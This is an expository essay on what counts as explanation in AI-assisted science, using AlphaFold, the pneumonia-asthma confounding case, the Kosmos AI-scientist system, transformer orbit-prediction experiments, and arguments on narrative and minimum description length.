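# Analysis and narrative in AI-driven science, and whether people can audit machine-made explanations

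## What counts as an explanation in science done with AI

For most of its recent history, artificial intelligence (AI) in science has meant machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit the data. Scientists use such models to predict the shapes of proteins, the weather and the course of diseases. In the past few years they have also begun to use systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search the literature, analyse datasets and draft reports. Philosophers of science generally count both prediction and explanation among the aims of science, and it is easy to mistake an accurate prediction or a fluent report for an explanation. How much a scientist can explain with the help of an AI system depends on the system's role in the study and on what is being explained.

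### Predictors, methods that read them, and AI scientists

The simplest role an AI system can play in science is to predict. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented the best-known case in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. AlphaFold, a neural network from the London laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, calls it the first practical way to predict accurately the structure of the vast majority of proteins from sequence alone, and gives part of the credit to decades of laboratory work on protein structures. Manyika (2026), a senior executive at Google, which owns DeepMind, reports in *Introductory Notes* that over 200 million structures have been released and more than 3.3 million scientists have used them. AlphaFold gives these scientists a protein's shape but does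 not explain why the chain folds that way. Some commentators take successes of this kind as a sign that science can manage without theory.

Other tools interpret a model that has already been trained. Scientists need them because it is often hard to tell from a model's parameters what it has learned from data. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with the records of Portuguese school pupils. A simple linear model is easy to read. It predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the pupil's grade in Portuguese exceeds the average. A neural network with access to all the pupils' recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a large value for one of its weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged,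 depending on all the other weights. To find out how the network's predictions vary with the Portuguese grade, a researcher has to probe it from outside, for instance by averaging its predictions over the pupils who share each grade. The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after training for a model that was not designed to be readable.

An AI scientist goes further and carries out several steps of the research with little human direction. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. A person supplies a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten data analysis and literature search tasks and stores summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500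 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports, citing either a published paper or the relevant code notebook for every statement.

One Kosmos run on solar cells included a predictor, a method for interpreting it and a written report. Kosmos was given sensor readings of temperature, humidity and solvent vapour from the manufacture of perovskite cells (perovskites are a family of light-absorbing crystals) and asked how those conditions affect the cells' efficiency. It fitted a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, to estimate the chance that a cell would perform well. It then computed SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input variables according to how much each contributed, and wrote up the findings.

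### Explanations of a model, of the world, and for a reader

People use the word "explanation" for at least three products of a run like this. The first is an explanation of the model's output, such as the answer that the random forest gave a particular cell a high score because of the humidity during heating. Whether that answer is correct depends only on the forest. The second is an explanation of the natural phenomenon. A materials scientist is more likely to want this kind, and to ask why solvent vapour in the chamber should weaken the current that a cell delivers. Whether the answer is true depends on the crystals and the vapour, even if no one ever trained a forest on them. The third is the report itself, a written account that selects and orders results for a reader. It can make claims about both the forest and the crystals, and either kind of claim can be wrong.

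Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes understanding a model from understanding a phenomenon, and observes that computer scientists tend to want the first and scientists in other fields the second. In practice, it is easy to mix up the two by accident. "Humidity matters most" may mean that humidity affects the forest's score or that it affects the cells, and a reader can't tell which from the wording. Freiesleben and colleagues find that published studies of crop yields, personality traits and rainfall often imply that effects found in a model also hold in the world, even though the researchers know that their analyses describe the model.

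### Phenomenon, predictor and explanation

Here *f* is the phenomenon, the natural process under study; *p* is the predictor, an AI model fitted to data about *f*; and *h* is the explanation, a person's or machine's account of either. The notation comes from Oh, but Oh uses *h* for the learned model and *p* for the explanation.

The predictor *p* matches *f* when its predictions agree with observations that were not used to fit it. For protein structure, the test is a community experiment called CASP, which has run since 1994. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how research groups receive protein sequences unrelated to those of known structures and try to predict their shapes, while other laboratories determine the same shapes by experiment. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

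The explanation *h* matches *p* when it correctly describes what the model computes. Researchers call this faithfulness, and they test it, for example, by changing an input that the explanation picks out and checking whether the output changes as expected. In a model simple enough to read directly, like the linear formula for school grades, *h* is little more than *p* in words, so it matches almost automatically. A post-hoc explanation is a separate approximation of the model, so it can fail to match.

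For *h* to match *f*, the claims in the explanation have to be true of the world, and establishing this takes evidence from outside the model. Oh gives the example of a study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of human pancreas tissue and then used post-hoc methods to see which parts of the images the models relied on. The results suggested that fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones, might be related to the disease. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from fat cells to islets in the tissue and found it significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. This finding is about the tissue rather than the model, but it is still an association and doesn't show whether the fat cells affect the islets.

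It is tempting to suppose that if *h* matches *p* and *p* matches *f*, then *h* must match *f* as well. This does not follow, because a predictor can match a phenomenon in one respect and miss it in another. Suppose that *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome. When the measure of error is the mean squared error, the best possible predictor is

E[*Y* | *X*],

the average outcome among cases with those inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues draw the consequence that even an ideal model of this kind can only help with questions about which values of *Y* tend to accompany which values of *X* in the population that supplied the data. What would happen to *Y* if somebody intervened and changed *X* is a different question, and a researcher needs further assumptions or an experiment to answer it.

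### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks performed best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

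No doctor would expect pneumonia patients with asthma to die less often than other pneumonia patients, but the records showed that they did. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the care these patients received. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of the others. It is hard to think of a more likely explanation, but the paper gives no treatment figures to support it, so readers have to rely on the word of people who knew the project.

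In the notation, *f* is the course of pneumonia in real patients, including the care they receive; *p* is the trained model; and *h* is the sentence "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia". The sentence is true as a statement about *p* but false as a claim about what asthma does to a patient. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.86% had died, and fitted a model that adds up a separate score for each of 46 features and for a few pairs of features. A person can look at the asthma score by itself, and it again lowers the predicted risk. The model also matched *f* by the usual test, since its AUC of 0.857 on patients outside the training data was the highest of the methods compared.

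The probabilities show where it goes wrong. Leave the other features aside. The risk that a model learns for patients with asthma is

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, other care) × P(other care | asthma).

If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, their recorded death rate mostly reflects how patients did with that care. In an invented example, 95 in 100 patients with asthma get intensive care, 5% of those die, and 30% would die without it. The model then learns a risk of about 6%, well below the average of nearly 11%. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home needs to know the 30% risk, but it hardly shows in the records because so few of these patients went without intensive care.

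If the hospitals had used the model, it would have marked patients with asthma as low-risk. According to slides from a later talk (Caruana, 2017), low-risk patients would be treated as outpatients, given antibiotics and told to call if they did not feel better. Patients with asthma would therefore have lost the care that made them look safe. Checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, because the patients in the test data had been treated in the same way at the same hospitals, so the first sign of it could well have been additional deaths.

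The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because, although it had learned the same thing about asthma, its users could simply change the weight on that feature. The researchers had inferred that the networks learned the asthma pattern, since a cruder method had found it in the same kind of data, but nobody had observed it in the networks directly. They knew how to repair it, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not find out which other patterns of the same kind the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe. The later, readable model partly supports this concern, because in it chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that aggressive treatment explains these patterns too, though they had not yet confirmed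 it.

The case supports readable models, as people often say, but readability only made the asthma pattern visible. Recognising that the pattern was misleading took medical knowledge. Doctors find it reasonable that cancer raises the predicted risk, but nothing in the graphs themselves shows that only the asthma effect is misleading. In a field where nobody knows beforehand which way an effect should run, a researcher could mistake a graph like the one for asthma for a discovery. Caruana and colleagues warn that although the graphs accurately show how their models make predictions, the models rest on correlation, and some of the graphs would change shape if someone added or removed other features and retrained the model.

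### Reading, grasping and checking

Several terms that discussions of AI in science use loosely can take a fixed meaning from this example. Interpretability is the study of what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs; plotting the asthma score is a small piece of it. Intelligibility is a property of a theory or an account, and an account has it if a competent person can grasp it and reason with it. A doctor who hears that intensive care was keeping asthmatic patients alive can work out at once what would happen without the intensive care. (Caruana and colleagues apply "intelligible" to models, in roughly the sense of "readable".)

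The story about intensive care is also a narrative, an account that selects some facts, orders them and links them by cause or significance. It leaves out the other 45 features and most of what happened to 14,199 people, but it makes sense of a graph that was baffling without it. Finding out whether it is true takes an audit, which here means a check of stated claims against evidence, code, data or proof, with a record of what the checker did and did not examine. To audit the asthma story, a checker would use the hospitals' treatment records to compare the care of patients with and without asthma. Freiesleben and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the inspection of a model by someone who distrusts it and checks it against known facts or norms. A scientist has to trust a model to some degree to learn about the world from it, and they think that trust should come only after several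 rounds of such inspection.

The doctors in the pneumonia project could follow the rule about asthma, and they knew enough to see that it was dangerous. Scientists who work with AI cannot always count on understanding a result or knowing enough to judge it. One question this raises is whether science needs explanations that people can understand. Manyika asks whether recent advances amount to better predictors, greater speed and scale, real breakthroughs or new understanding, and judges that most so far are better predictors or gains in speed and scale. He also reports that the researchers Mario Krenn and Heather Champion question whether scientific progress still requires human understanding.

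The other question is whether people can check machine-made explanations. Kosmos attaches a source to every statement in its reports, so readers can look up any single claim. Finding out what a run overlooked or misread is a much larger job. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a full paper. At that pace, reading the 1,500 papers behind an average run would take 375 hours, not including time to check the code.

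## Whether science needs more than accurate predictions

Scientists already use many predictions that they cannot explain, and it is fair to ask whether they lose anything by it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, approach the question with a thought experiment. They imagine an oracle that is never wrong about how a particle physics experiment will turn out, what a chemical reaction will produce or what a protein does. Such an oracle would transform science and technology, but Krenn and colleagues think that scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. The argument behind this reaction has three premises and a conclusion:

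1. Science aims at understanding the world as well as at predicting and controlling it.
2. Understanding is some person's grasp of a subject.
3. People can have accurate predictions about a subject without understanding it.
4. So a science that only predicts misses one of its aims.

This conclusion is about science as a whole, so scientists can accept it and still keep a useful model that people cannot interpret, as long as someone is also working on the explanation.

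Explanations are also useful to people who care only about prediction, because they help people see where a prediction is likely to fail and what to try next. Doctors who knew about the intensive care, for instance, could tell where the pneumonia model would mislead them. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, adds that theories people can read help them find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect findings from different fields. Jeannot compares an unreadable theory to a chess engine, whose moves players trust because the engine wins, although even grandmasters cannot always explain them. That may be good enough in chess, where the rules stay the same, but scientists often want to know what will happen when conditions change.

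### What it means to understand something

Krenn and colleagues adopt an account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks because scientists can test whether its conditions are met. On this account, people can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. The theory that a gas consists of fast-moving molecules easily meets this standard. Anyone who has learned it can work out without a formula that heating a sealed tin of air will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

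By this criterion, a theory can be intelligible to some people and not to others. A theory that baffles one generation may be easy for the next, and de Regt and Dieks treat visualisation as one tool that can help scientists make a theory intelligible. The criterion also does not require the theory to be true. Krenn and colleagues set the question of truth aside, noting that some philosophers think false theories can lead to genuine understanding. The false claim that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia would count as intelligible, since a doctor can draw consequences from it without doing any arithmetic. Intelligibility can therefore be only part of what scientists want from an explanation.

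Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, favour an account that puts more weight on communication. On this account, understanding a system means being able to characterise its features, convey them so that others can reconstruct them in their own minds and, where possible, manipulate the system. In their example, astronomers know the basic forces at work in a galaxy and can run simulations that closely reproduce what telescopes show. Grasping how the behaviour of the whole galaxy emerges from those forces, and how a particular structure developed, is a further achievement, and Ting and colleagues think astronomers need narrative to pass this on.

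Both accounts allow that AI can help people understand. Krenn and colleagues reviewed the literature, asked dozens of scientists how computers had led them to new ideas, and distinguished three roles. A system can act as a "computational microscope" that provides information experiments cannot yet supply. For example, simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein revealed unexpected functions of the sugar molecules attached to it. A system can also inspire new ideas. In one search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure, the computer found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process in acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the principle under high pressure without running a simulation.

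In both of these roles, a person turns the computer's output into understanding. In the remaining role, the computer itself understands. Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this as of 2022, but they propose a test for it. A teacher, either human or machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student, and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's in a range of contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding by their standard.

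### Whether prediction is enough

Some philosophers and statisticians would reject the argument's first premise. Krenn and colleagues cite Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is but regarded understanding as a subjective by-product of science with no importance for philosophy. De Regt's criterion partly answers this objection because it requires more than a sense of having understood. A scientist must be able to say what a theory implies in a new case, and a colleague can check whether they can.

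Other critics give understanding a lower priority than prediction, though they do not think it is subjective. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses two of them, the statistician Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, a widely used machine-learning method. Breiman describes a kind of modelling whose goal is a function that predicts well, whether or not it reveals how the variables are related. Vapnik also treats prediction as the important goal. The paper concludes that opacity hinders only a narrow set of scientific goals, provided that a scientific community can check predictions against its own standards. This is a reasonable point about much applied work, but it does not refute the first premise, because understanding can still be one of several aims. Krenn and colleagues say that hardly any scientist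 would deny that understanding is an aim, although they give no figures.

Doctors have prescribed metformin for type 2 diabetes since the 1950s, though researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. Patients did not have to wait for an answer, because trials could show that the drug worked without showing why. The case is a good argument against the view that people should never act on a result they cannot explain, but it is a weaker reply to the practical argument for explanations. A trial shows what happened to patients like those who took part. Without a mechanism, it is harder to tell whether the drug would help people with a different illness or how to design a better drug. Researchers have also kept looking for the mechanism, which suggests that they want more than a reliable effect.

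*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses what would happen to scientific understanding if AI systems came to understand more than people do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, does not think the question is new. He asks whether the programs that solve the equations of fluid flow ever understood physics better than the people who used them. Those programs rely on equations that people devised, but he says machine learning lets scientists skip that step and train a model directly on data. He expects this to help with collective phenomena such as piles of sand, which nobody can usefully reduce to a few equations. These models may not explain anything, but they can be accurate enough and much faster than a traditional calculation.

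The comparison shows that scientists can accept results without following every step of the calculation. Ting and colleagues recall that some astronomers used to dismiss simulations as not real theory, but the field now treats them as a legitimate part of its knowledge and keeps checking them against observations. They suggest that opaque AI models may follow a similar path. But the older programs were intelligible because of the step that LeCun says machine learning can skip. An engineer who knows the equations of fluid flow can predict, without running a program, that a more viscous fluid will damp small eddies. An engineer who has only a trained network has to run it to find out.

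LeCun says that much of science consists of choosing a good representation, and he doesn't argue that science should give up on ideas people can use. His example is the planets that sometimes appear to move backwards in the sky. Once people think of the Earth as one of several planets orbiting the Sun, it becomes obvious that this must happen whenever the Earth overtakes another planet. This is very close to what de Regt and Dieks mean by seeing a consequence without calculating it. A representation that a network learns could be just as good for prediction and still give people nothing comparable to think with.

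Some also dispute the premise that understanding has to be a person's grasp. An AI system that passed the test Krenn and colleagues describe might seem able to achieve the aim of science alone, but this would be hard to establish without people, because the test requires the system to explain the theory to a human student. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that critics ask too much of AI explanations, since human scientists cannot reliably observe their own reasoning either. On its view, an explanation need not report the process that led to a conclusion, but it should give colleagues what they need to assess the conclusion, see what it implies and decide where to challenge it. This is a good reason not to insist on seeing inside every model. It also supports the argument for intelligibility, because colleagues cannot do any of those things with an account they do not understand.

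### Opaque models and missing evidence

People can predict without understanding, but an opaque model can still help them understand, according to the philosopher Emily Sullivan. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports her argument that understanding is limited by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity.

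The medical examples fit her view well. The later pneumonia model was readable, but nobody had evidence linking its score for asthma to the disease itself. The models of pancreas tissue were opaque, but the researchers supplied some evidence of this kind by taking measurements in the tissue. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also cites Helen Meskhidze, who argues that cosmologists gain understanding when they use machine learning alongside simulations of many bodies moving under gravity. That understanding depends on the simulations, though, which are not opaque.

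Sullivan's argument corrects a common overstatement but leaves intact the premise that science needs more than accurate predictions, since she does not claim that accurate prediction always brings understanding. Evidence linking a model to a phenomenon can show that the model is right for the right reasons, but somebody still has to extract those reasons in a form that people can use. Until then, an opaque model remains unintelligible by de Regt's standard, even if the evidence for it is excellent.

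AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a good test of these views. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, says in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to search one by one. AlphaFold learned enough about the constraints on folding from about 150,000 known structures to find an approximately correct shape within seconds, which he considers at least good enough for practical purposes. Krenn and colleagues call AlphaFold an oracle that does not directly provide new understanding, although it may help people to reach it. A correct prediction helps biologists considerably in understanding what a protein does, because its function depends largely on its shape, but it does not explain why the chain folds into that shape.

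Some philosophers would say that AlphaFold's users understand something about folding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) draws on a broad notion called objectual understanding, which means knowing a domain and grasping how the things in it are connected. The connections can be probabilistic, and a person can have some of this understanding without an explanation. If so, a biologist who has learned which kinds of sequence tend to produce which shapes understands folding to a degree. The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. The premise that people can predict without understanding is secure if understanding means knowing why something happens, but much less secure if a grasp of reliable patterns is enough.

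### Whether machine learning is free of theory

A more radical view is that science no longer needs theories. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, announced "the end of theory", arguing that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlations and stop proposing models of what causes them. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, quotes his claim that data can "speak for themselves" and finds milder versions of this view among working scientists. For example, a joint publication of the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute described the standard scientific use of machine learning as a search for patterns that ignores where the data came from and what scientists already know about the system.

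Andrews replies that machine learning is a form of induction, which means drawing general conclusions from a limited number of cases, and that induction always needs assumptions from outside the data. Researchers have to decide what to measure, at what scale, and which events count as instances of the same thing. They also have to choose a type of model and a measure of success. Andrews supports this point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. If every possible relation between inputs and outputs is equally likely, then no learning algorithm does better than any other on unseen cases, averaged over all those relations. An algorithm can outperform another only in a world that suits its assumptions. Andrews admits that it takes some licence to apply these theorems to induction in general.

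AlphaFold shows how much theory can go into a successful model. It compares a protein's sequence with evolutionarily related sequences. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together across these relatives, they may well touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold also receives known structures of similar proteins as templates, and it explicitly represents the relations between pairs of amino acids. Biologists' knowledge of evolution and chemistry guided all these choices. Andrews warns that researchers who try to suppress such assumptions can mistake an arbitrary modelling choice for a discovery about the world.

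The case against Anderson is convincing about the inputs to machine learning. But Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include any background knowledge or concept of the thing under study. Someone sympathetic to Anderson could accept that people choose the data and the type of model and still claim that nobody has to propose a mechanism. Using theory to build a model also doesn't guarantee that its output will be an explanation. For example, AlphaFold's designers used a good deal of biology, but its output is a set of coordinates.

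### A transformer that predicts orbits

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives three reasons why a model may predict well. It may have identified a causal structure, captured a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or exploited an accidental regularity in its training data. Accuracy on similar data does not show which reason applies. To learn more, researchers can train a model on a phenomenon that people already understand and check whether it has learned the known theory.

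In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but did not explain the ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived them from general laws of motion and gravity, which also apply to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that could predict orbits as well as Kepler had also arrived at Newton's physics.

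They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. The network had 109 million parameters, and the training data contained 20 billion tokens (the units of data a transformer processes). On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

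Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised from small amounts of new information. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of a solar system, and the state determines what happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the state, and they trained a separate copy of the network on each. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, they compared the copies' predictions using the quantity

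−E[(*m*(*x*₁) − *m*(*x*₂))²],

where *m* is one of the retrained copies and E is the average over all of them. The value is close to zero when the copies treat the two inputs alike. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, this would happen mainly for inputs with similar states. In fact, the copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

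A further test used gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to predict this force, first for the planets of our own solar system, with the true force supplied at 1% of the points. The predictions for the remaining points were poor, although a simple method with access to the true state did well with the same amount of data. They also retrained the network on thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions followed. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve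 distance at all. With access to the true state, the comparison method led to Newton's law every time.

The experiment strongly supports the premise that people can have accurate predictions without understanding, because it shows that a nearly perfect predictor need not contain a usable version of the law behind its data. It is weaker evidence about what AI can discover in general. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and the network could predict well without using the force. Vafa and colleagues also trained a fairly small network on positions alone. They mention earlier work in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a different kind of network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

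Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its codes represented space only roughly, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances or forces. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task, in which the network received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

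Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the results were reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. A standard approximation shows why so short a memory might help. If Δ*t* is a short interval of time, then

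*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²,

where *r* now stands for the planet's position and *a* for the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out something like *a* to predict the next one, whereas a network with a long record can fit a curve and continue it.

The networks with longer memories also made more accurate predictions, so a researcher choosing on accuracy alone would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, which would support the practical argument for explanations. Liu and colleagues also used a different method from Vafa and colleagues. They showed that the force could be read from the network's activity, but not that the network would use it when learning a new task.

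The successful memory length came from known physics, since under Newton's laws two recent positions are enough to predict the next. This fits Andrews's view that a learner's assumptions matter as much as its data. Both groups also needed to know the right answer to run their tests. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the Newtonian state, and Liu and colleagues had to know to look for force. In a field whose basic laws are still undiscovered, researchers would not know what to test for.

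## Detailed analysis and narrative in science

When scientists have no established theory to guide them, they have to work out an account from the data, partly by detailed analysis and partly by narrative. Detailed analysis is quantitative work that keeps track of many variables and cases, as well as the residuals, which are the differences between a model's predictions and the observations. The author of a narrative selects and links only some of the facts, and so tells the reader what matters. Few scientists would give up either, but scientists disagree about how much narrative should shape what they publish.

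### What makes an account a narrative

Morgan (2022), in *Narrative*, argues that the essential feature of narrative is showing how things relate to one another. A table of the chemical elements or a list of fossils sorts things by their characteristics, whereas a narrative connects things of different kinds. A chronicle lists events by date but leaves out the connections between them. For example, a chronicle of a pneumonia patient's hospital stay might record her admission, transfer to intensive care and discharge. It becomes a narrative when someone adds that doctors transferred her because of her asthma, and that she recovered because of the transfer.

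A narrative need not follow chronological order. In *Narrative science and narrative knowing*, Morgan and Wise (2017) suggest that ordering may matter more to narrative than time does. For example, dates may hardly matter in an anthropologist's account of how a street gang deals with the police, local politicians and rival gangs.

A narrative explanation accounts for an event by showing how earlier events or conditions led to it. It can be wrong even if every fact in it is right, because the causal links between those facts may be wrong. For example, the pneumonia patient may have had asthma, gone to intensive care and recovered, but she might have recovered just as well on an ordinary ward.

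Narratives usually have a narrower scope than theories. *Narrative risks in science writing for the lay public* (Muurlink and McAllister, 2015) borrows an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a king dies and then a queen dies. This narrative connects the two deaths without implying that queens generally die soon after kings, whereas a theory would have to make a general claim like that. The boundary is not sharp, because biologists' narrative of how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly covers every butterfly. Narratives can also depend on theories. The story about intensive care makes sense only to someone who knows roughly what the treatment does for the lungs.

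A summary also differs from a narrative, since it can shorten a dataset without linking anything, as in "About one patient in nine died." Narrative is also distinct from popularisation, which presents science to people outside the field. In *What Is Narrative in Narrative Science?*, Hajek (2022) concentrates on the narratives that scientists use in their work. For example, geologists' research articles contain single sentences that recount the history of a rock formation, and usually only a trained geologist would recognise them as narratives.

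Hajek also uses Robert Meunier's distinction between research narratives, which recount what the scientists did, and narratives of nature, which recount what happens whether or not anyone observes it. Most scientific papers contain both, and either can mislead readers.

### Analysis and narrative as compression

A thousand measurements are hard to think about, so scientists look for something shorter that captures what is in them. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a way of measuring how well they have succeeded. For data *D* and a hypothesis *H*, it adds up

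L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*),

where L(*H*) is the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to write down the hypothesis, and L(*D* | *H*) is the number it takes to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis. The principle favours the hypothesis with the smallest total.

Suppose an instrument takes 1,000 readings at known times. Each reading lies between 0 and 102.3, and the instrument rounds it to the nearest 0.1, so there are 1,024 possible values and each reading takes 10 bits. A plain table of the readings therefore takes 10,000 bits.

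Now suppose that the readings scatter around a straight line, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation σ is 0.4. A reader who has the line needs only the residuals to recover the readings. If δ is the rounding step of 0.1, a residual takes on average about

log₂(σ√(2πe) / δ) = log₂(4 × 4.13) ≈ 4.05 bits.

The line has a slope and an intercept, and 20 bits is a generous allowance for each. The same allowance for every coefficient of a more complicated curve gives these totals:

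| Description | L(*H*) | L(*D* given *H*) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of readings | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Straight line plus residuals | 40 | 4,050 | 4,090 |
| Curve with 50 coefficients plus residuals | 1,000 | 4,010 | 5,010 |
| Curve through every point | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

The curve with 50 coefficients follows some of the noise, which makes the residuals slightly smaller and saves about 40 bits, but its 48 extra coefficients take 960 bits. A curve with 1,000 coefficients can pass through every point, but it takes twice as many bits as the table it was supposed to shorten. Both curves are overfitted, meaning they treat noise as a pattern. Writing the coefficients less precisely would narrow the gaps, but the two-coefficient model would still need the fewest bits. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, make the related point that models no more complex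 than the data require discourage overfitting and tend to work better in new conditions.

A reader who has both the line and its residuals can rebuild the whole table. A narrative compresses the data much more, since its author usually leaves out the residuals. "The level rose steadily because the tank was filling" keeps roughly what the line contains, which is 40 of the 4,090 bits, and adds a cause that was not in the readings.

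Leaving out the residuals does no harm if they are only noise. But suppose 20 readings in a row are 2.0 too high, which is five standard deviations. Recording them as residuals from the line takes about 18 extra bits each, or 360 bits. Adding the start, end and size of the shift to the hypothesis takes only about 40 bits, so the shift belongs in the description. An analyst with the residuals would notice the shift, but a reader who has only the sentence about the tank could not.

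However, description length is no guide to causes. The shift might come from a faulty sensor or a second pipe, and the formula treats the two alike. It would also give a good score to the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often, because the rule helps shorten a list of which patients lived and which died. To decide between the sensor and the pipe, someone has to work out what else would be true in each case and check, and a narrative can help with this.

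### What narrative adds to analysis

Morgan gives the example of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. Each instrument recorded the earthquake second by second from its own location. No single record described the earthquake, so seismologists had to align the records and combine them into one account of what had happened where and when. They needed the detailed data to construct this narrative, and without the narrative they could not have seen what the data had in common.

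A narrative can also affect what scientists look for next. Palaeontologists who study mass extinctions have tried to explain the peaks in graphs of the fossil record. One account is that extinctions recur every 26 million years, possibly because of an unknown astronomical cause, and another is that each extinction had its own cause. A palaeontologist who accepts the first account has reason to look for a regular astronomical process, while one who accepts the second has more reason to study the rocks from each extinction separately. Morgan also describes a desire for "narrative closure", the satisfaction of closing the gap between the evidence and its explanation. This desire can motivate research, but it can also lead people to stop too early, because an account can feel complete before anyone has tested it.

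Morgan and Wise add that narratives make it easy for scientists to ask, at each turning point, what would have happened if conditions had been different. Scientists use simulations in the same way when no simple equation describes a system, as with the growth of a snowflake. They run the simulation with different settings and compare the possible courses of events it produces.

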